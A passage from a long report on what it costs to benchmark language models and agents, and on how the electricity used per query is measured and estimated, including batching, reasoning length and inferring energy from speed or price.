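The $85 at the bottom of HELM's range is misleading because it covered only about 60,000 queries to code-cushman-001, an OpenAI programming model. The most expensive model, AI21's J1-Jumbo, answered about 591,000. OpenAI's text-ada-001 answered slightly more for $168. J1-Jumbo cost 65 times as much because its price per token was higher. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000, including GPU time for the open ones.

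In 2025, Artificial Analysis spent 25 times as much testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks as it spent testing GPT-4o. GPT-4o answers directly and generated about 5.5 million tokens, while o1 reasons first and generated more than 44 million. o1 therefore cost more mainly because it generated about eight times as many tokens and had a higher price per token. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others.

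Benchmarks have also become more expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put the cost of evaluating that model in September 2026 at $3,013, an average of $1.67 per task. The company then changed its benchmark set, adding agent tasks in scientific research and a new coding test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the same model cost $6.24 per task on the new set, although its token prices had not changed.

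The total for the current top model is higher still. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. At list prices, the output costs $11,000, and the input would add $5,660 if every token came from the cache at 20 cents per million. The minimum total is therefore roughly $16,700, and the actual cost is probably higher because storing text in the cache costs extra.

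This is only about 50% more than HELM's most expensive model cost in 2022, but it pays for far fewer questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 5,156 questions and tasks in the current set, some of which the model attempts three or five times, for a total of 6,252 attempts. Each attempt by Fable 5.2 therefore cost at least $2.66 on average, while a HELM query to J1-Jumbo cost less than two cents. (Artificial Analysis also gives an average of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2. Multiplying that by the number of tasks would greatly overstate the total, because the average gives extra weight to a few hundred long agent tasks.)

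### What agent benchmarks pay for

The $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid for 21,730 attempts, at about $1.84 each. An evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, in which agents carry out tasks on websites. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project.

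They also paid for results they couldn't use. After testing one customer-service agent, they discovered that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to drop the agent from the analysis.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the leaderboard's cost at about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, with a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. The total adds up the leaderboard's own evaluations, including some that came after the original paper, so it is not an independent reproduction of the $40,000 figure, although Hugging Face calls it one.

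Charges for the agent's model can be a small part of the budget. On MLE-bench, agents train their own models, and a single pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that costs $2,700, about half of the total. The robotics study's $120,000 excludes more than 28,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would add about $70,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes.

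Grading an agent's work can also cost more than running the agent. On PaperBench, an agent using o1 ran up about $400 in API charges per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading the results with o3-mini cost $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading them with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, about twice the agent's own charges. OpenAI also made a version that doesn't run the agents' code, which costs about $4,200 per agent.

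A small agent study can still be very cheap. *CFAgentBench* used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens for all five runs of its 40 tasks. Those tokens would have cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's prices and $91 at Fable 5.2's.

### From one run to eight

Most of these budgets paid for a single run. Hugging Face argues that a credible result needs several, and uses eight as an example:

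| | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| PaperBench, one agent | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| MLE-bench, one agent | $5,500 | $44,000 |

Comparing six agents on PaperBench with three runs each would take 18 evaluations, or $171,000. Not every study needs eight runs, but caching would make extra runs only slightly cheaper than the first, because an agent's runs share only their opening prompt before each builds up its own history.

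Artificial Analysis limits the cost by repeating only its smaller tests. Models attempt its 40 physics problems five times each, but its 3,000 factual questions only once.

### Paying more for the same score

Part of the cost of evaluating an agent comes from its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around the model), so an expensive evaluation doesn't mean that the agent did well. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

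The table compares pairs of agents or models run on the same test. The first two rows are from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with some details from Hugging Face. The third is from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, and the last is from Artificial Analysis. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning.

| Test | Cheaper choice | More expensive choice |
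|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web, 300 tasks | GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold: 42% for $171 | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use: 40% for $1,577 |
| GAIA | Another agent: 57.6% for $1,686 | o3 with a general-purpose scaffold: 28.5% for $2,828 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench, 555 tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 83.6% for $16.12 | Claude Opus 5: 82.7% for $191 |
| Intelligence Index, October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 55 points at $1.27 per task | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 points at $10.04 per task |

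On Online Mind2Web, each completed task cost about $1.36 with the cheaper agent and $13 with the other. Their accuracy differed by two points, which is too little to show which agent is better, since each score comes from a single run of 300 tasks and has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. One can conclude only that the cheaper agent did about as well for a ninth of the price.

The model and the scaffold both differ in that comparison, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, so moving Claude to SeeAct to save money might reduce accuracy.

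The score difference on CRM-Agent-Bench is also tiny, at five tasks out of 555. Its costs cover only the agent being tested, not the models that simulated users and judged the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had an introductory price, but that price would have to rise nearly 12-fold to close the cost gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that someone might choose to save money, cost $40.62 and scored only 76%.

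On six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Switching Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest raises its Intelligence Index score from 35 to 58, but makes each task cost ten times as much.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2025 that more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. They ran each reasoning setting once, so some of those results are probably noise, and the models are now old. Still, a researcher can't assume that the highest setting is worth its price without trying a lower one on the same questions.

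### Who can afford to test the models

Hugging Face argues that these costs are moving evaluation into the companies that build the models. Universities, journalists and government safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. If only the developers can afford enough runs for a reliable result, outsiders can't properly check what the developers report. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* raised the same worry in 2025, when the most expensive test it described cost less than $3,000.

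There is some direct evidence that cost prevents evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues skipped a $20,000 test, and OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups couldn't afford the full one. These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted how many evaluations have been prevented this way. Broad testing was already expensive in 2022, when HELM cost $100,000 in total.

Developers also have the advantage of not paying list prices to use their own models. If serving a model costs 22% of its price, as Wickham estimated for Kimi K3, a developer could run $320,000 worth of tests on its own models for about $70,000.

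#### Waiting for prices to fall

The cost of testing can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the Intelligence Index score of GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

That helps researchers who need a certain level of performance, but not those who need to test the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leading models keep getting more expensive to run. Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much per task on the Intelligence Index as its predecessor, even though its token prices are lower.

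Waiting for prices to fall also defeats the purpose of tests meant to give early warning, because by the time an outside group can afford to test for a dangerous capability, many other people can afford to use it. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough testing of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year.

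#### Studies that don't need the best model

Much research needs neither a frontier model nor an agent, and its costs are tiny in comparison. For example, a political scientist could use Claude Haiku 5.5 to sort 10,000 news articles by topic for $1.10, or $11 for ten runs, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens per article.

A simulated survey in which a model answers 50 questions as each of 1,000 respondents takes 50,000 queries. At 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens per query, the survey would cost $3 on Haiku 5.5. On Fable 5.2, with 300 output tokens per query to allow for some reasoning, it would cost $800. Checking the results against human coders or real respondents would probably cost far more than the queries.

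This reply works for anyone who can choose the model, but not for a researcher whose question is about a particular expensive model, such as whether Fable 5.2 behaves safely as an agent.

#### Credits from the developers

Companies also give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI provided credits for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and in 2022 providers covered the cost of testing their private models for HELM. But in a HELM test of whether models reproduce copyrighted text, the researchers wanted many answers per prompt and generated only one because their credits were limited.

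Credits also let a company decide who tests its models and how much. Commercial testers can have close ties to developers too. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5 before its release. None of this shows the results were biased, and the leaderboard published a very poor result for OpenAI's o3 on GAIA despite the credits. Its researchers also had money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton University, so they did not depend on OpenAI alone.

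## How the energy of a query is measured, and what the measurements show

Published figures for the electricity used to generate a short answer range from 0.04 Wh to more than 20 Wh. Model size explains part of that range. Most of the rest comes from differences in which equipment the researchers counted and how many requests they ran at once.

### What Google counted

The measurement boundary of an energy figure is the list of equipment and activities that it includes. In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues drew a wide boundary around Google's Gemini assistant and divided the 0.24 Wh of the median text prompt into four parts:

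| Part | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Building overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

(The shares come from unrounded figures and add up to 101%.) Accelerators are the chips that run the model, either GPUs or Google's equivalent, TPUs. They need a host computer with ordinary processors and memory. Google keeps some machines idle to handle a surge in traffic or a failure. The overhead is mainly cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a data centre draws divided by the electricity its computers draw. Google's average is 1.09, so the buildings add 9 Wh for every 100 Wh that the computers use.

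Google measured energy use at each machine's power supply over a day or longer. The total includes the energy used by the smaller models that classify prompts, route them and rank answers.

The median prompt uses only 0.10 Wh on a narrower boundary, which counts only the working accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a laboratory test on a fully loaded chip. Including the whole fleet adds 0.04 Wh, and counting the other three parts adds another 0.10 Wh.

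Even the wide boundary leaves out model training, data storage, the user's device, and the networks between the user and the data centre. It also leaves out the network inside the data centre, which Google judged negligible for a text prompt. This network may not be negligible everywhere, and Oviedo and colleagues allow 10% for networking in their estimates for a large fleet, based on Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of AI servers.

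Google did not publish the length of the prompts and answers or the mix of models behind the figure, so nobody outside Google can convert 0.24 Wh into energy per token. The figure is also for May 2025. A year earlier the median was 33 times higher, or about 8 Wh, and Google credits most of the fall to better models. Because the median was changing so quickly, the May 2025 figure is a poor guide to the Gemini models of December 2026.

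### Reading the meters

Researchers without access to a provider's machines measure open-weight models on machines they own or rent. *TokenPowerBench*, by Niu, Zhang and colleagues, combines readings from several sensors. Nvidia's GPUs report their own power draw, counters in Intel processors measure the processor and memory, and the server's management controller or a power strip in the rack measures the total. The software labels each reading as prefill or decoding, so it can divide the energy by phase as well as by component. GPUs typically account for more than 60% of the total, and fans for a few percent.

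Many studies measure only the energy used by the GPUs. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, made more than 32,500 measurements on rented cloud machines, where they had no access to sensors for the other components. They justify leaving those components out by citing an earlier finding that the processor, memory and disk use only about 12% of the energy. At Google, though, the host's processors and memory use 30% of an active machine's energy, so measuring only the GPUs could miss more than 12%.

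The choice of which components to count can reverse a comparison between two machines. Yang and Armour ran the same models on a small desktop computer, Nvidia's GB10, and on a workstation graphics card. The GB10 used 39% less energy than the card when they counted only its GPU, but 3% more when they counted its whole chip package. The second comparison is fairer because the GB10's GPU reading leaves out memory, while the graphics card's reading includes it.

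Researchers also choose which part of a run to count. Yang and Armour discard the first 10% of each run, when the chip isn't yet fully loaded, and the last 15%, when it is running out of work. This makes models easier to compare, but a provider also has to power its machines during quiet periods.

### Microsoft's formula

Oviedo and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in the journal *Joule* in 2026, calculate the energy without a meter:

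*E* = (PUE / 3.6) × *P* × *L* / *S*

Here *E* is the energy of a query in watt-hours, *P* is the server's power in kilowatts, and *L* is the number of output tokens. *S* is the throughput, the number of tokens per second that the server generates for all its users together. The 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds (kilojoules) to watt-hours.

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws at most 10.2 kW, and about 70% of that, or 7.14 kW, in normal use. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of server time and uses 0.93 kilojoules, or 0.26 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 0.31 Wh.

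The study draws 10,000 random combinations of input values. Server power is mostly between 40% and 90% of its maximum, the PUE is mostly between 1.05 and 1.40, and answer lengths follow an exponential distribution. The throughput comes from published benchmarks of three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters (weights).

| Median answer length | Median energy | Middle half of the results |
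|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.31 Wh | 0.16 to 0.60 Wh |
| 5,000 tokens | 3.91 Wh | 2.15 to 7.05 Wh |

The energy needed for a short answer depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1 uses 0.63 Wh and Llama 3.1 405B uses 0.39 Wh, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama uses 0.09 Wh and Mixtral 8x22B uses 0.06 Wh.

Throughput is probably the least reliable input to the study's energy estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B on the same type of server, with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, one of the study's sources gives 2,050 tokens a second and another gives 3,662. The energy estimate is inversely proportional to throughput, so using the lower figure makes the estimate for the same answer 1.8 times as high.

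The formula counts only output tokens directly, which adds little error for ordinary prompts. When Oviedo and colleagues also counted a 500-token prompt, the median changed by no more than 6.5% for short answers and 0.2% for long ones.

### Why a lone prompt uses so much

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain what the number covers or how OpenAI got it.

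In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy of a query without access to the servers. They multiplied the time a model's API took to answer by the power of the server they thought it ran on, then divided by the eight requests they assumed were sharing it. If 16 requests shared the server at the same speed and power, the estimate would halve.

Two projects publish measurements of the energy use of open-weight models. ML.ENERGY uses the kind of software that providers use and processes many requests together. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ML.ENERGY's latest results. AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but is unlike how a busy service runs.

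The table compares figures for short answers, which are 300 to 370 output tokens long where the sources give a length. Oviedo and colleagues collected the ML.ENERGY and AI Energy Score values.

| Source | Model | Method | Wh per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Gemini assistant | Measured, full boundary | 0.24 |
| Altman | ChatGPT | Unexplained | 0.34 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Three large open-weight models | Estimated, server and building | 0.31 |
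| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o | Estimated, eight requests at once | 0.42 |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 405B | Measured, GPUs only, batched | 0.21 |
| Caravaca and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Measured, GPUs only, batched | 0.35 |
| Caravaca and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Measured, GPUs only, one prompt | 21.7 |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 70B | Measured, GPUs only, batched | 0.04 |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Measured, GPUs only, one prompt | 1.72 |

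The first six figures all lie between 0.21 and 0.42 Wh, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. The figures cover different equipment, and nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows how large the models in the first two rows are. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services, so they have an interest in reporting low numbers. A better test is to compare results for the same model. ML.ENERGY's 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B covers only the GPUs. Google's total for the full boundary is 1.72 times the energy of its working accelerators. Multiplying ML.ENERGY's figure by that ratio gives 0.36 Wh, which is close to Microsoft's estimate of 0.39 Wh for the same model.

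The two results from Caravaca and colleagues differ by a factor of 61, even though the model and the length of the answer are the same, because prompts processed together share the energy needed to keep the chips running. In their tests on a cluster of 16 GPUs, one prompt took 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 Wh, while a hundred prompts together took 29.4 seconds and used 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each. These figures imply that the cluster's average power rose by less than half, from about 5.1 kW to 7.4 kW, while it produced answers 52 times as fast.

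The extra energy needed to process requests one at a time is sometimes smaller. When Yang and Armour did this on an eight-GPU server, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average as with full batches, and between 2.9 and 18.5 times as much in individual tests. They used hard mathematics and programming problems, whose long answers limit how many requests fit in memory, so batching probably saved less energy.

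Oviedo and colleagues conclude that tests and estimates without batching and other standard optimisations overstate the energy a large service uses per query by 4 to 20 times. They reduce AI Energy Score's result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 1.01 Wh to allow for a more compact number format, which still leaves it at 11 times their own estimate. The International Energy Agency's figures are roughly 4 times theirs for DeepSeek-R1 and roughly 20 times for Mixtral 8x22B. The unbatched measurements are still correct for someone who runs a large model on private hardware and sends it one prompt at a time.

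The often-repeated figure of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT query is out of date. Alex de Vries calculated it in 2023 from the specifications of older chips, assuming that GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and that queries were not batched. Caravaca and colleagues found a browser extension that still applied 2.9 Wh to every query, whatever the model or the length of the answer. A reasoning answer can use about 3 Wh today if it is long.

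### What reasoning adds

Microsoft's 3.91 Wh for long answers is probably too low for the models and chips in the study. The number of tokens rises nearly 17-fold from the short answers to the long ones, but the energy rises only 13-fold, because the fitted throughput increases with answer length and then levels off. In the benchmarks behind the fit, however, throughput eventually falls. With 128-token prompts, Llama 3.1 405B generated 4,572 tokens a second for 2,048-token answers, but only 2,911 for 4,096-token answers. Two smaller models slowed by more than a quarter. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their method likely underestimates the energy of very long answers.

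Later tokens are more expensive partly because the model has to read its stored numbers for all the text so far. If the prompt has *L*_in tokens and the answer has *L*_out, the number of stored tokens it reads over the whole answer is about

*L*_in × *L*_out + *L*_out² / 2

With the example study's 500-token prompt, this is 195,000 for a short answer and 15 million, or 77 times as many, for a reasoning answer.

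*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) builds an energy formula from such counts. The formula predicted the GPU energy of 13 models with an average error of 12%, about a third of the error of earlier formulas. It uses a model's published dimensions, whereas Microsoft's method needs new throughput data for each model. However, it has no term for batch size, so it can't by itself give the energy of an answer from a busy provider.

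Long answers also mean that fewer requests fit on the chip at once. Chung and colleagues measured this with Qwen 3 32B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning, on a single B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

| Qwen 3 32B | Conversation, no reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Most requests at once | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token, 128 requests at once | 0.209 | 0.312 |
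| Joules per token, fullest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per answer | 0.026 Wh | 0.61 Wh |

An answer with reasoning had 11 times as many tokens and used 2.1 times as much energy per token, so it used 23 times as much energy in total. Across all the models tested, problem solving with reasoning used 25 times as much energy per answer as conversation. If the factor of 2.1 per token also applied to Microsoft's models, a 5,000-token answer would use about 11 Wh instead of 3.91 Wh.

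Yang and Armour found a much smaller effect. Across 44 pairs of configurations, turning reasoning on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average. It raised the score by a median of 4.5 points but lowered it in eight pairs. Their energy result differs mainly because they used the same questions with reasoning on and off, while Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with difficult problems. A model can write a long answer to a mathematics question even with reasoning off. The 3.7 figure is more relevant to a researcher deciding whether to turn reasoning on for a fixed set of questions, unless the answers without reasoning would be very short.

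A model that generates fewer tokens than another can still use more energy. In Yang and Armour's tests, ranking models by the number of tokens they generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order by energy use. Two of Google's small Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

Because answers differ so much, a single figure per query is less informative than it was when most queries were short chats. Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* for reporting energy per completed task instead, which would also cover agents that call a model many times.

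### Medians and totals

Google's 0.24 Wh and Microsoft's 0.31 Wh are both medians. A median describes a typical query, but multiplying it by the number of queries does not give the total energy. Suppose nine answers use 0.3 Wh each and one uses 10 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, and multiplying it by ten gives 3 Wh, but the ten answers use 12.7 Wh.

Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. For each day, it ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that served the middle prompt in that ranking, and reports that model's average. Models less efficient than that one could use a hundred times as much energy without changing the result.

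Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because a small share of prompts, those with many tokens or run on underused machines, raises the mean and varies a lot over time. The median is a reasonable way to describe one person's typical prompt, but a total must include the high-energy prompts too, and the study doesn't report the mean needed to calculate it.

Microsoft's study does give totals. A billion short queries a day use 0.73 GWh (a gigawatt-hour is a billion watt-hours), or 0.73 Wh each, more than twice the median. Part of the difference is a factor of 1.31 for running a whole fleet of servers, which the figure for a single query leaves out:

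1.10 (networking) × 1.08 (uneven demand over the day) × 1.10 (spare machines) = 1.31

Dividing 0.73 by 1.31 gives a mean of 0.56 Wh, which is still 1.8 times the median. Most of that gap comes from the long tail of answer lengths, which alone makes the mean number of tokens 1.44 times the median. The rest comes from differences in model, power and PUE.

In a second scenario, 10% of the billion queries have long answers, and the total rises to 1.7 GWh. The 900 million short queries use about 0.66 GWh. The 100 million long ones use the remaining 1.04 GWh, which is about 60% of the total, or roughly 10 Wh per query.

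### The energy of the example study

The example study's answers have the same typical lengths as Microsoft's short and long queries, so Microsoft's mean energy figures, including the fleet factor, give the example study's energy use.

| | Energy per query | One run of 1,000 questions | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.73 Wh | 0.73 kWh | 7.3 kWh |
| Reasoning answers | 10.4 Wh | 10.4 kWh | 104 kWh |

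Ten runs take about 7 kWh with short answers and about 100 kWh with reasoning. A 100-watt television left on would use 7 kWh in three days and 100 kWh in six weeks. Both totals allow for some answers being much longer than most. If every short answer had exactly 300 tokens and every reasoning answer exactly 5,000, the totals would fall to roughly 5 and 72 kWh. Multiplying the medians would have given only 3.1 and 39 kWh.

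Using the mean instead of the median also raises the estimated energy per correct answer. With one attempt at each question and 602 questions solved, the estimate rises from 6.5 Wh per solved question, based on the median of 3.91 Wh, to about 17 Wh.

The electricity costs much less than the tokens. At Yang and Armour's illustrative price of $0.20 per kWh, 104 kWh costs about $21, while ten reasoning runs on Fable 5.2 cost $2,040. Fable's energy use is unknown, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

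Differences between long and short answers average out over 10,000 queries, which makes the total more predictable. But an error in the throughput, the server's power or the assumed type of model affects every query in the same direction, so it does not average out. With the other assumptions unchanged, ten reasoning runs on DeepSeek-R1 would use about 280 kWh, because its median for long answers is 10.6 Wh. Newer chips would lower the total. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 88% of their language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%.

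A researcher who runs the model privately could use far more energy than any of these estimates. Caravaca and colleagues measured 21.7 Wh for a prompt processed by itself on Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, sending the 10,000 short queries one after another would take 217 kWh for the GPUs alone, compared with about 3.5 kWh in full batches.

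## From a bill to an energy estimate, for closed models and agents

The estimate of about 10 kWh for one reasoning pass of the example study comes from open-weight models. A customer who bought the same tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 has no equivalent figure. No AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, as Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) points out. The customer knows the speed, token count and cost of the answers, and researchers have tried to estimate the energy from each of these.

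### Matching by speed

In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a method called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The group ran more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. It varied the chips, the batch size and the way each model was split across chips, and measured speed and power in more than 2,400 test runs.

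The group then matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it. Saporiti (2026), in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?*, says the match is based on speed. The power measurements for those open models give a range for the closed one. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* adds the energy used by host computers, idle machines and building overhead. Its default PUE is 1.45, which makes every figure a third higher than it would be with Google's average of 1.09.

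Gemini needs a different method because Google runs it on its own TPUs, whose energy use outsiders have no tool to measure directly. The group starts from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed, the known power draw of TPUs and assumptions about how Google deploys them. It repeats the calculation with many random values for the uncertain inputs to get a range. Google's figure is for May 2025, so it may be a poor starting point for recent models.

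The group reports these results:

- For the same task, the choice of model changed the estimated energy more than 30-fold.
- Higher tiers, such as Claude Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones, such as Claude Haiku.
- On the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session more than 100 times as much.
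- In about one comparison in five, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.
- A model's release date had no meaningful relationship with its energy use.

The comparison between models assumes that they all process the same number of tokens, but some models write much more than others, which adds to the differences. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, used the average number of tokens that each of 16 open models generated on a benchmark of 2,157 agent tasks. Their estimates for the whole benchmark ran from 24 kWh to 1,800 kWh, a 76-fold range, even without the energy of processing input. They could not cover closed models because they used EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that requires a model's size.

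### What speed can't reveal

Speed alone is not enough to estimate an answer's energy use, because a slow answer can come from a large model, which uses more energy per token, or from a crowded server, which uses less. When Caravaca and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B on 16 GPUs, a prompt processed with 99 others took less than twice as long as one processed alone, but used a thirty-sixth of the energy.

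That is an extreme case, since no busy provider would give 16 GPUs to one customer, and Sustainable AI Group tests its open models under realistic loads. But realistic loads vary too, and Adolf argues in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026) that the energy per token for the same model on the same chip can change tenfold with the number of people it is serving. Saporiti notes that Anthropic's models have the highest estimates. If Anthropic serves more users at once on each server than its competitors do, its models would answer more slowly, and matching them to open models by speed could make them look less efficient than they are.

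In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp and colleagues compared response times to match a Mistral model behind an API to one of their own set-ups, a pair of Nvidia H200 chips handling one request at a time. Mistral's servers presumably handle many requests together, in which case they would use much less energy per answer than that set-up. The researchers acknowledge that testing more configurations might find a closer match.

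Some evidence also supports matching. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) checked time-based estimates against energy measurements from equivalent models on their own machines, and found they could infer which GPU an API was using from its response times. Knowing the GPU rules out some possibilities, but the load remains unknown.

A method can also work well on open models but fail on closed ones. In early tests, *Breaking the ICE* (2025) predicted the energy use of open models from public benchmarks with an average error of about 15%. The paper warns that a vendor's own hardware and software can change efficiency significantly, and outsiders cannot measure the resulting error.

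Sustainable AI Group calls CLEER a stopgap estimate and would replace its figures with trustworthy measurements from a provider. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap News that providers who think the numbers are wrong should "come out and prove it with some actual data". Until one does, CLEER is better evidence that models differ greatly in energy use than of how much any particular model uses. According to Saporiti, its data did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 in October 2026.

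### Energy per dollar

Wickham instead used a server's power draw to estimate the energy used per dollar of a bill. The server was the same eight-chip one used to estimate Kimi K3's hosting cost. Its chips draw about 11.2 kW at full load, and the rest of the server draws about 1.5 kW. Wickham assumed a PUE of 1.25 and a load of 75%, then divided the month's electricity by the month's tokens.

The result is too high because the calculation counts the penalty for part load twice. Wickham assumes that the server draws 30% of its full power when idle. If the rest rises in proportion to the load *u*, the server draws 0.3 + 0.7*u* of its full power. At 75% load that is 82.5%, or 13.1 kW including the building. The server produces 75% as many tokens as at full load, so each token takes 0.825 / 0.75 = 1.10 times as much energy.

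Wickham gets this 10% right, but then adds it to the server's total power and divides by the reduced number of tokens, which already reflects the penalty. The error is visible in the table's 17.5 kW figure, because a server can't draw more power at three-quarters load than at full load.

| | Wickham | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Power at full load, with building | 15.9 kW | 15.9 kW |
| Power at 75% load, with building | 17.5 kW | 13.1 kW |
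| Electricity in 30 days | 12,600 kWh | 9,400 kWh |
| Tokens in 30 days | 93 billion | 93 billion |
| Energy per million tokens | 0.14 kWh | 0.10 kWh |
| Energy per dollar, at $0.69 per million tokens | 0.20 kWh | 0.15 kWh |
| Energy for $5,871 of use | about 1,200 kWh | about 860 kWh |

Wickham spent $5,871 on coding agents, but only $645 of that was for Kimi K3. To estimate the energy used by the other models, mostly Claude, Wickham assumed that a model costing ten times as much per token also uses ten times as much energy per token.

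That assumption adds about 250 kWh to the estimate, only because the other models cost more per token than Kimi K3. Wickham's records total about 6.0 billion tokens, at an average of $0.98 per million. If every token had used as much energy as a Kimi K3 token, the total would be about 610 kWh.

### How little of the price is electricity

Wickham defends the assumption by arguing that electricity is the main cost of serving one more token, but admits that companies probably don't price their models very rationally. The point about electricity is fair for a server with spare capacity, but customers pay the full price, and electricity is a tiny part of it.

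Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives the average US electricity price as $0.15 to $0.20 per kWh after inflation. At those prices, the 0.15 kWh used per dollar spent on Kimi K3 costs two to three cents. Electricity is lower in Wickham's hosting budget, at $700 a month, or about one cent per dollar. The remaining 97 to 99 cents pay for chips, buildings, staff and profit.

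A price can therefore change a great deal without any change in energy use. When Google ended its promotion on Gemini 4 Carbon, the price doubled overnight. Anyone estimating energy from the bill would have concluded that the model's electricity use had doubled too.

Price is still a reasonable guide to which of two models uses more energy, but a poor guide to how much more. A larger model occupies more chips for longer, which uses more electricity and costs more. Sustainable AI Group's one-in-five result means that the cheaper model usually used less energy.

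Fowler and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly 15 times cheaper than Kimi K3 per output token and about six times cheaper per task. They describe the two models' environmental footprints as roughly the same, but their totals for the full benchmark are 1,700 kWh for Kimi K3 and 460 and 869 kWh for two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even on those totals, a dollar spent on DeepSeek would have used 1.6 to 3.1 times as much energy as a dollar spent on Kimi.

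The example study illustrates how large the error could be. At 0.15 kWh per dollar, one reasoning pass would use 0.4 kWh on Claude Haiku 5.5, 11 kWh on Kimi K3 and 30 kWh on Fable 5.2. This 80-fold range comes entirely from the price list. The Kimi figure is at least plausible, since Microsoft's method gives about 7 kWh for large open models if every answer has exactly 5,000 tokens.

Using the energy per token instead gives a much worse estimate. At 0.10 kWh per million tokens, the reasoning pass's 5.5 million tokens would take only 0.55 kWh on Kimi K3, a twentieth of the estimate from the bill. That rate is an average for coding agents, whose tokens are mostly cached input. A study that pays mainly for output needs a separate rate for each kind of token.

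### Rates for each kind of token

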